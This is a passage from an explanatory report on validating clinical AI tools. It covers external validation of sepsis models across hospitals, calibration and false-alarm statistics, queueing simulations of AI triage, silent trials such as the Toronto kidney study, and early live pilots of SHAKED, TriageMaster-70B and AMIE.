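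The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some of the patients who most need help. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the model's predictions are unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would cut sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

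Staff saw the new model's alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because doctors responded to them. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

### How researchers pool results from different sites

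Hospitals' AUCs differ partly by chance, because each comes from a limited number of patients, and partly because the model really does better in some places. A random-effects meta-analysis separates the two:

AUC_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here μ is the average AUC across hospitals, u_i is the true difference between hospital i and that average, and e_i is chance error. The standard deviation of u_i, written τ, measures how much hospitals truly vary. A related statistic, I², estimates the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain:

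I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, with Q = Σ (AUC_i − mean AUC)² / s_i²

k is the number of sites and s_i is the standard error at site i. If chance were the only cause of variation, Q would be about k − 1 and I² about zero.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) used this method on 22 studies of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. For the first sepsis model, they found a pooled AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70) and an I² of 99.7%. An I² this high does not show that the differences between hospitals were large. With tens of thousands of patients at each hospital, chance error is close to zero, so even small differences would give a value close to 100%.

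The confidence interval is easy to misread too. It describes the average hospital, while a hospital that is thinking of adopting the model wants to know its own likely result. A prediction interval answers that:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier of about 2.3 for 11 sites. A rough calculation from the 11 published AUCs gives an interval of about 0.50 to 0.80, or from no better than chance to fairly good. Even this range is based on a narrow set of hospitals, since nine of the 11 results come from the nine-hospital network and the other two from Michigan.

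The review also covers Epic's readmission model, which estimates the risk that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. Its pooled AUC was 0.70, compared with the 0.73 Epic reported. Results ranged from 0.76 at one of Duke's hospitals to 0.51, little better than chance, among patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics.

In a statement reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the review by saying that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models, that the current sepsis model has local adjustment built in, and that Epic already advises customers to validate locally. The first point is fair, and the study at four health systems supports it. But many organisations were still running the first version in 2025, and the second version's results varied a good deal even after local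 adjustment.

### Prevalence and false alarms

Hospitals with the same model and the same cut-off can have very different shares of false alarms. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

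The invented triage tool from earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. When 10% of patients were urgent, its PPV was 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. At a hospital where only 2% are urgent, its PPV would be 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. Staff there would get about six false alarms for every correct alert, even though the tool distinguishes urgent patients from the rest just as well.

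In practice, sensitivity and specificity change between sites as well. MetroHealth had the least sepsis of the four health systems, yet its PPV was higher than Michigan's because its specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6% instead of 20%.

Sepsis is rarer still among children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) independently tested a model at two emergency sites of a large children's health system. After the model went live, 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) involved sepsis. At that prevalence, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV below 3%. The model did worse than its vendor had reported when the evaluation accounted for the cut-off and timing of real alerts.

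Care at the two sites improved anyway. The alert interrupted the nurse, and the team then met for a "sepsis huddle". Children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner than before, and the average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, which could be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the model's effect from that of the huddles or other changes in those years.

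### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch is the most encouraging case. Researchers at Duke University trained this neural network on patients seen at Duke's hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015, and Duke has used it in routine care since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 past encounters at four Summa Health emergency departments in Ohio, two attached to hospitals and two freestanding. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 without retraining on Summa's patients.

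Results at a working cut-off varied more between sites than the AUCs did. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports that if each site chose a cut-off at which 20% of alerts were correct, sensitivity would be 76% at the largest department but 27% at the stand-alone department in Green. Yet Green had the highest AUC of the four, 0.960. A model can have a high AUC because it easily gives the many obviously well patients lower scores than the few with sepsis, even if it can't pick out those few without many false alarms.

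The gap between Sepsis Watch's 0.92 and the 0.63 from Michigan is not enough to conclude that Duke built a better model, because the two tests differed. The Summa test covered everyone who came to an emergency department, most of whom were not very ill, while the Michigan test covered patients in hospital. Valan and colleagues also looked only at the first 36 hours, left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, and used a different definition of sepsis. Several of them work at Duke or at a company, Cohere Med, so an outside team should repeat the test. The four emergency departments also belong to a single health system.

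### Calibration at a new site

To check a model's calibration at a new hospital, researchers compare predicted and observed risks on the log-odds scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(r / (1 − r))

Here r is the predicted risk and p is the share of patients with that prediction who turn out to have the condition. The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of 67%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 33%.

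The calibration intercept is the value of a when researchers fix b at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average, which often happens when it is used at a new hospital where the condition is rarer. With an intercept of −0.7, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of about 11%. The AUC doesn't detect overestimation or underestimation of this kind, because raising or lowering everyone's risk in this way leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

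Studies with several sites should report the calibration intercept and slope for each site and how much they vary between sites, but most don't. Patel and colleagues wanted to include calibration in their review, but too few studies had reported it.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) examined the calibration of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, without showing clinicians the scores. The average gap between the score, read as a percentage, and the observed risk was about 5 percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of patients have sepsis. A nurse who read a score of 60 as a 60% risk would be wrong, because at every cut-off fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

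### Why results differ between hospitals

Case mix seems to explain a large part of the variation. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC was 0.89 for all 198,494 encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and a model can easily rank most of these patients below someone with pneumonia and low blood pressure. The same effect probably raised the AUCs at MetroHealth and Emory, where the median visit lasted about five hours, compared with roughly a day or more at Michigan and OHSU. MetroHealth's AUC of 0.92 may therefore reflect its mix of patients more than how well the model fits that hospital.

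The signs of sepsis differ between departments even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services and found that 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Some of this difference may reflect the number of patients in each service, since small groups rarely give significant results. Lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, was the only variable with a significant link in all nine services.

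Hospitals also order tests at different times and for different reasons. Many models use whether a test was ordered as an input. A lactate order helps predict sepsis if doctors order the test mainly when they suspect sepsis, but it carries little information at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone. Futoma and colleagues call such variables a blessing and a curse in *Generalization in Clinical Prediction Models* (2021). Dutta and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's sepsis model did not lose accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition when they kept only predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics, a clear improvement on the first version. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

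Several of these causes probably contributed to the drop in performance reported in a Berlin study, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026). The researchers ran a sepsis prediction model trained on American intensive care records, unchanged, on 40,132 admissions to eight German intensive care units. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The model used missing tests as inputs, and the researchers note that these may reflect the habits of one site. The German records also had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from several days of antibiotics, and some of the drop may come from these labels.

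The definition of sepsis changes the score even when the hospital, the patients and the predictions all stay the same. Dutta and colleagues tried three definitions in common use:

- Sepsis-3, used mainly in research and the definition on which they had trained the model, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89.
- SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospital quality, gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94.
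- Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public health surveillance, gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.

That spread of 0.09 is almost as wide as the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth. Billing codes add more variation because they depend on each hospital's clerks and payment rules as well as the patient's illness.

Finally, researchers can score each patient once, using the highest predicted risk during the stay, or score every 15-minute prediction separately. For the second version of Epic's sepsis model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second, with PPVs of 14.5% and 4%. The first method gives higher figures partly because an alert can count as correct even if sepsis begins days later. The second would be more informative for a nurse who has to decide what to do now.

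### One general model or a local version

The cheapest local change is to the cut-off. Each hospital can choose it by weighing missed cases against false alarms, and net benefit puts both on one scale:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which staff think an alert is worth their time. If they would accept nine false alarms to find one case, t is 10% and each false alarm subtracts one ninth of a case from net benefit. With the tool in the PPV example, net benefit is 7 cases per 100 patients when prevalence is 10%, but about 0.5 when it is 2%. One cut-off may not suit all patients within a hospital either. Dutta and colleagues found the best balance of sensitivity and specificity at a score of 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

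Recalibration goes further by correcting the model's intercept and slope with local data, so that roughly 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Neither method changes how the model ranks patients. If the AUC is poor because local patients or testing habits are different, only retraining can help, which needs far more data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for its second version. The two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, so each would need nearly three years to collect enough. By then the oldest records might no longer match current practice.

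Sharing data within a health system is a reasonable compromise. Mass General Brigham trained one model on about 250,000 encounters from across its system, and the AUC was 0.89 at the two small hospitals and 0.88 at its academic centres. Other developers train a separate model for each site, as with the triage tool TriageGO, but a locally trained model can learn a hospital's poor practices. If doctors at one site often recognise sepsis late, the local records will contain late labels.

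It is still unclear how much retraining adds. Epic's second version did better than the first everywhere, but Epic also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis when it added local training. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had fine-tuned the model, so the study had no untuned copy to compare it with. Sepsis Watch did well in Ohio with no retraining, but the American model did badly in Berlin. A hospital could sensibly start by testing the general model on its own patients, then set a local cut-off and recalibrate if the model ranks patients well, and consider retraining only if it doesn't.

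## Simulations and silent trials before clinicians see the output

A hospital that has tested an AI tool on its past records still doesn't know whether the tool will work on live data, or who would wait longer if it changed the order of the queue. The hospital can study both questions before the tool affects anyone's care. A simulation is a computer model of a department in which imaginary patients arrive and wait, with and without the tool. In a silent trial, the tool runs on real patients, but the staff who treat them don't see its output.

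### Simulating a radiologist's queue

Radiologists often read scans in order of arrival. AI triage software flags scans that seem to show an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves them to the front of the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these devices. They don't add radiologists, so a shorter wait for some patients means a longer one for others. In two papers, FDA staff used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how much shorter and longer these waits become. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) covers one device and one disease. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several devices and diseases.

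Take a single radiologist who needs 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. Scans arrive at random. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short, a few are very long, and the time left on a scan doesn't depend on the time already spent. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait is:

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes

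S is the average reading time and ρ is utilisation, the share of time the radiologist is busy. Now suppose that urgent scans take up 10% of the radiologist's time, that the software identifies them perfectly, and that the radiologist always finishes the current scan first. The average waits become:

W_urgent = S × ρ / (1 − ρ_u) = 8 / 0.9 ≈ 9 minutes

W_other = S × ρ / ((1 − ρ_u) × (1 − ρ)) = 8 / (0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 44 minutes

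Here ρ_u is the share of the radiologist's time spent on urgent scans. The 8 minutes is the average time left on the current scan, since there is an 80% chance that the radiologist is reading one, with an average of 10 minutes left. Nearly all of an urgent patient's wait is therefore for the radiologist to finish that scan. If the radiologist interrupted it to read the urgent one immediately, urgent patients would wait about 1 minute and other patients about 46.

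Urgent patients save 31 minutes and the others lose about 4, which looks like a good trade, but the saving depends on how busy the department is. At 30% utilisation with the same mix of scans, everyone waits about 4 minutes anyway, and perfect sorting saves urgent patients about 1 minute. Thompson and colleagues also found that a device saved more time with one radiologist on site than with two.

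Real software makes mistakes. The same formulas give the average waits, in minutes, for less accurate tools:

| Software | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | All urgent scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 40 |
| Perfect | 9 | 44 | 9 |
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 10 | 48 | 13 |
| 90% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 14 | 71 | 20 |
| Flags every scan | 40 | – | 40 |

At 90% specificity, false alarms barely slow the urgent scans that the software flags. Missed cases matter more, because the one urgent patient in ten whom the software misses waits 48 minutes, longer than with no software. At 50% specificity, the software flags more than half of all scans, and an urgent patient it misses waits 71 minutes.

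Mastrianni and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated brain scans, with an average reading time of 30 minutes and a utilisation of 80%. Their software looked for a blocked large artery. As they lowered its cut-off, the time saved for patients with a blockage rose until the software flagged about 20% of scans without one, and then fell. The software did not look for subdural haemorrhages, which are bleeds between the brain and the skull. The delay for patients with these bleeds grew from less than 15 minutes to about 50.

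In another scenario, they added a tool for subdural haemorrhage but none for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a different and often deadly bleed. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited much longer than they would have without any AI. The delay shrank when the researchers made the subdural tool less specific, because it then flagged some subarachnoid bleeds by mistake. A hospital that tracks only patients with the conditions its software targets would miss this kind of harm.

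The single-device version has been checked against real data once, at the University of Chicago. For scans that showed a blood clot in the lung, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, calculated savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. The measured savings were 22.2 and 2.8 minutes. The agreement is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the 22.2 minutes runs from 6 to 39. The researchers also excluded about a third of the scans because the recorded times showed the report finished before the scan.

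The formulas apply to any software that sorts a queue with a yes-or-no flag, including triage software in an emergency department. A waiting room is harder to simulate because patients get worse or leave, several clinicians work at once, and a nurse may overrule the software. More detailed simulations can include these events and limits on beds and staff. The limits matter because a warning can't get a patient into intensive care if no bed is free. Researchers seldom build such simulations; Lam (2026), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found at least 886 studies of clinical decision support over three decades, fewer than 3% of which simulated the wider path of care.

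### A silent trial step by step

A simulation needs the tool's sensitivity and specificity as inputs, and a silent trial can measure them at the hospital that plans to use the tool. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from a urology clinic at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The patients were infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. It often goes away on its own, but some infants need surgery, and finding out which ones can take years of ultrasound scans, as well as tests that involve radiation or a catheter. The team had trained a model to predict from an ultrasound image whether a child would need surgery. Their roadmap has three stages: development on stored data, a silent trial, and a clinical evaluation in which the output can affect care.

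A model under test should receive data in the same form and at the same time as it would in routine use. From August to December 2020, researchers in Toronto ran a model on kidney images from current clinic visits. Its AUC had been 0.90 on stored images kept out of training, but it was 0.50 on the new ones, no better than chance. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged every kidney.

The team considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the image files were different. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney helped only a little. The stored images had been JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so more tests on the stored images would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to about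 0.85.

The team should freeze the model and its cut-off while it collects results, because testing a model on the same patients used to tune it makes it look better than it is. The figure of 0.85 has this weakness, since the researchers used those patients to find the fix. They then retrained the model on the old and new images and tested it on different patients in a second silent period. The AUC was 0.91, which is much better evidence that the fix worked.

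**Hidden output.** The clinicians in Toronto did not see the predictions; a separate research team recorded them. Hiding the predictions protects patients from an unproven model and keeps the model from influencing the decisions used to judge it. A surgeon who knew that the model predicted surgery might be more inclined to operate, and the prediction would then count as correct.

Researchers later find out what happened to each patient and compare it with the stored prediction. In Toronto the outcome was whether the child had surgery. Surgery is easy to find in the records, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Children with hydronephrosis also stay under observation for years, so a study with a short follow-up could count a child as healthy who later has an operation.

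The clinicians in Toronto wanted a sensitivity of 90% because they considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. The team set the cut-off on separate data and then applied it to the silent trial. Hospitals can also use the silent period to count how many alerts a day each possible cut-off would produce.

Kwong and colleagues compared the model's results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and the family's postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group. Specificity varied much more but stayed above 50%. Such comparisons need many patients in each group. If a group contains 20 obstructed kidneys and the model detects 19, the sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

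Before the silent trial starts, it makes sense to write down the conditions for going live, such as a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of false alerts per shift and a limit on how long the output may take. Otherwise a team that has spent a year on a model may find reasons to accept whatever result it gets. The Toronto tool took less than a minute per prediction, and clinicians thought it would be useful. The paper presents these results as preparation for a clinical trial and doesn't report a decision to deploy the tool.

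### Current practice and the CANAIRI proposals

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles and included 75. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site found to be true, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The review found relatively little about how people would work with the tool or what patients and staff thought of it. Teams also disagreed on what to call this kind of study and what it was for.

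Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others did "the bare minimum". The complaint is fair, because a hospital that knows only that a model's AUC was 0.85 during a silent trial can't tell how many alerts its nurses would get or whether the alerts would come in time.

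The review is part of the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), which is writing guidance for silent trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), the group proposes using silent trials to check not only accuracy but also whether the data are secure, whether the hospital's systems can run the tool, which cut-offs suit local patients, how the output would fit into the working day and whether the tool is fair to local groups. The group also wants patients to take part in the process.

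Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The Toronto trial is a good argument for this, because its first model would have been useless in the clinic despite an AUC of 0.90 on stored data. McCradden and three other members of the Toronto team are also CANAIRI authors, so some of the evidence for silent trials comes from people who advocate them.

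A strict rule requiring silent trials would be hard on small hospitals. Kwong and colleagues say a silent trial requires enough patients, AI expertise, systems for storing the data and the model, and a senior clinician who can secure funding. Many rural hospitals are short of all of these. Vendors also update their software often, so a hospital that needs a year to collect enough cases may get results for a version it can no longer buy. The rule could let similar hospitals share one trial, with a shorter technical check at each site.

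### Predicting admission at Mount Sinai

One large prospective study comparing a model with triage nurses comes close to being a silent trial. For *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025), Nover, Bai and colleagues asked nurses in New York's Mount Sinai Health System to record at the end of triage whether they expected the patient to be admitted. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses did this for 46,912 visits. The paper reports that the study included six hospitals, while Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes a seven-hospital health system.

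The model was trained on more than a million earlier visits. It averaged two predictions, one from a set of decision trees that used age, vital signs, medical history and ESI level, and one from a language model that used the text of the triage note.

| | Nurses | Model, cut-off 0.30 | Model, cut-off 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% | 21.2% |
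| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% | 99.3% |
| Share of predicted admissions that were correct | 52.2% | 60.6% | 88.4% |

At a cut-off of 0.30, the model identified more of the admitted patients than the nurses did and raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy is less informative here because 81% of the patients were not admitted. Nurses at other hospitals may perform very differently. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, 2025) found that nurses in a community emergency department were right 85.8% of the time but identified only 36.6% of admissions.

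The best cut-off depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. If staff reserve a bed for each predicted admission, a false alarm keeps a bed empty while another patient waits in a corridor. With a cut-off of 0.30, staff would have reserved about 175 beds a day across the visits in the study, 69 of them unnecessarily. With a cut-off of 0.70, they would have reserved about 36, only 4 of them unnecessarily, but the model would have missed nearly four in five admissions. The lower cut-off may still be good enough for deciding how many staff the wards need that evening.

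Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve accuracy, which was 86.2% for the combination and 86.7% for the model alone at a cut-off of 0.50. The Mount Sinai researchers took this as a sign that the AI was a strong predictor by itself, but the model already relied on the ESI level the nurses had assigned and the triage note they had written. The researchers also combined the predictions by a simple vote, and the nurses could answer only yes or no. Their predictions might have added more if they could have said how sure they were.

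The paper does not say whether the model's predictions were hidden from staff. The researchers did not test real-time performance, and they extracted the nurses' answers from the triage system later, so they probably ran the model on the records afterwards. In that case, staff had no predictions to see. The study is good evidence that the model could predict admissions from triage data from after its training period. It doesn't show that the predictions would arrive within seconds on a busy evening, which a full silent trial would test. Mount Sinai planned to use the model live next and measure whether patients waited less time for a bed.

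### The limits of silence

A silent trial hides predictions from clinicians, so it can't measure how they would respond to them. They might ignore the predictions, disagree with them or follow them too readily. A doctor who is unsure whether to send an older patient home may decide to admit after seeing an 80% predicted chance of admission. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* leaves automation bias, overrides and unintended effects on workflow to later studies in which clinicians see the output.

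For the same reason, a silent trial can't measure effects on patients, but it can set an upper limit on some of them. For a sepsis model, researchers can count the patients it flagged before a doctor ordered antibiotics. If there were 5 in a month, the alert could have led to earlier treatment for at most 5 patients, however well staff responded. *AI as an intervention* (2025) similarly suggests measuring an early outcome that is closely linked to the one that matters.

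The accuracy measured in a silent trial can also change once clinicians see the output. If a warning leads to prompt treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the warning will count as a false alarm.

### Consent and hidden warnings

Patients in a silent trial usually don't give individual consent. In Toronto, the hospital's ethics board approved the study, and national law and the hospital's rules did not require written consent from parents. The usual argument for not asking is that the patient's care stays the same and the main risk is to privacy. Requiring consent would also exclude people who are too ill to give it, and they are often the most important patients to test an emergency tool on.

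American ethics boards tend to treat these studies as low-risk but still require review. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), the studies typically qualify for a faster review. The board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device, and researchers must check for bias between groups.

Of the 44 families who answered the Toronto questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, and some felt they didn't know enough about AI. The question was about AI in care rather than silent testing, so the answers don't show whether parents would object to a silent trial. A waiting-room notice with a way to opt out would take little effort and would respect the wishes of any who object.

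It is harder to decide what to do when a silent model flags a patient who seems to be in danger. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) notes that running a model silently complicates informed consent and equipoise, the uncertainty about which option is better that justifies withholding one in a trial. This uncertainty is real at the start of a silent trial. The first Toronto model flagged every kidney, and acting on its output could have put healthy infants through needless tests. Unproven warnings can also distract doctors from patients who need their attention.

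The argument weakens as evidence builds up, and it was never strong for findings that a person can check in seconds. If software marks a large bleed on a brain scan and a medically trained researcher can see it too, the researcher knows the patient is in danger and should tell the treating team, however accurate the model is overall.

A silent trial can have a clinician outside the treating team review the most serious flags and alert the treating team under a written rule. The researchers then record each such case and report it separately, because the warning may have changed the patient's care. This takes staff time and slightly weakens the trial. Some teams may prefer to store the outputs unread until the trial ends, so that nobody has to withhold a warning they have seen. The outputs then can't affect care during the trial, but if the model proves accurate, the team will find patients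 in the records whom a phone call might have helped. For conditions that can kill within hours, having a reviewer seems worth the staff time and the slightly weaker trial.

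## First live pilots in emergency departments and clinics

Clinicians or patients see the AI's output in a first live pilot, unlike in a silent trial. Researchers keep the study small and watch it closely because the tool may fail in ways that no test on stored data could reveal. The main questions are whether the tool is safe enough to continue with, whether people use it and how it fits into their work.

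A pilot is usually too small to show that patients benefit. A randomised trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a large benefit, such as a fall in deaths among emergency patients from 2% to 1.5%. The three pilots described here had between 100 and 1,138 patients. They tested SHAKED, which advises emergency doctors in Israel, TriageMaster-70B, which assesses chest pain in China, and AMIE, a Google system that interviewed patients in Boston before a clinic visit.

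### The DECIDE-AI guideline

In 2022 an international group of experts published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early live studies of AI that supports clinical decisions. The review *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the DECIDE-AI checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the intended patients and users, the tool's place in the care pathway and the outcomes it might change. They should report how often people used the tool, how often they agreed with it and whether this changed over time. They should also report errors, risks to patients and any changes to the software during the study.

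According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the experts considered including clinicians' trust but left it out because there is no accepted way to measure it. They also left out interpretability, because a tool may be useful even if clinicians can't follow its reasoning. They disagreed about changing the software during a pilot, because doing so has advantages for design but makes the results harder to interpret.

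DECIDE-AI covers only reporting, so a team can complete every item even if its pilot was badly designed. It is still useful because complete reporting lets other people see the flaws.

### How the three systems worked

SHAKED is a tool that combines several LLMs. It analyses the data of emergency patients at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and flags unusual cases (Ynetnews, *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, 2026). *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the pilot, which was published in *Nature Medicine*. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department. Only the doctors in one unit had the tool. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) appears to describe the same project. Rambam registered it as an observational study, which suggests that the researchers did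 not randomly assign patients to the two units.

TriageMaster-70B estimates whether chest pain comes from acute coronary syndrome, which means a heart attack or unstable angina. Doctors normally rely on an electrocardiogram (ECG) and on troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, designed the model to use only the patient's account, medical history and vital signs, partly because rural Chinese health centres may not have these tests.

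The researchers trained an open LLM, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, in two stages. It first learned to reproduce step-by-step clinical reasoning from about 90,000 question-and-answer pairs, which came from the records of 316,245 patients. It then produced several answers to each case, and the training rewarded those with a correct diagnosis and consistent reasoning. The live pilot covered 512 adults with chest pain at four hospitals. The emergency doctor recorded an impression of the case before seeing the model's risk estimate and explanation, and could overrule the model.

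AMIE interviews patients by text chat. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, which it uses to choose the next question. It then summarises the case for the patient to correct, and ends with possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it between April and November 2025 with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic. Each patient used AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and the clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor.

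The three teams measured quite different things:

| | SHAKED | TriageMaster-70B | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Adverse events | No count of harm reported | Chats that a supervisor had to stop |
| Accuracy | Expert review of 100 outputs | Comparison with the hospital's final diagnosis | Comparison with the diagnosis in the chart after eight weeks |
| Treatment plans | Same expert review | None produced | Blinded ratings alongside the doctors' plans |
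| Workflow | Length of stay, consultation time and use | Time per case, compared with later review by cardiologists | Surveys and interviews |

### Zero stops and zero adverse events

AMIE had the closest supervision. A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen, ready to interrupt if there was a risk of harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient or if the patient asked to stop. The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check that the supervision worked.

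Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but they added something in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for saying a past operation was still to come. Without supervision, the first two gaps could matter a great deal.

A count of zero is also compatible with some risk. If each chat has a probability p of going badly, the probability that n chats all go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for p:

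(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 100 chats, the limit is about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If every patient had used AMIE, a 3% risk would have meant that about 44 chats needed stopping.

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, which was the main worry about ChatGPT Health. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and those without a laptop or desktop computer. Two people had to leave during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or mental health problem that did not match the reason on their booking, so a clinic that screens patients by the booked reason will miss some who should not be using the chatbot.

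The SHAKED researchers found no adverse events. This result is most informative about patients whose doctors opened the tool. If half of the 1,138 patients were in the SHAKED unit and doctors used the tool for half of those, it could have affected the care of about 285 people, and the upper limit on the adverse event rate would be about 1%. Some harms, such as those from a missed diagnosis, may also come to light only weeks after the patient has gone home.

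### Chest pain triage at four hospitals

On 16,428 stored cases, TriageMaster-70B had an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.890 for a panel of 20 cardiologists who read the same information. Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 92.3% in the live pilot of 512 patients, 164 of whom had acute coronary syndrome. The model therefore identified about 159 of the 164 and missed about 5, and it raised about 27 false alarms among the other 348. These counts are approximate because no whole numbers of patients give exactly the published percentages. The researchers do not report what happened to the patients the model missed, or whether their doctors noticed the mistake.

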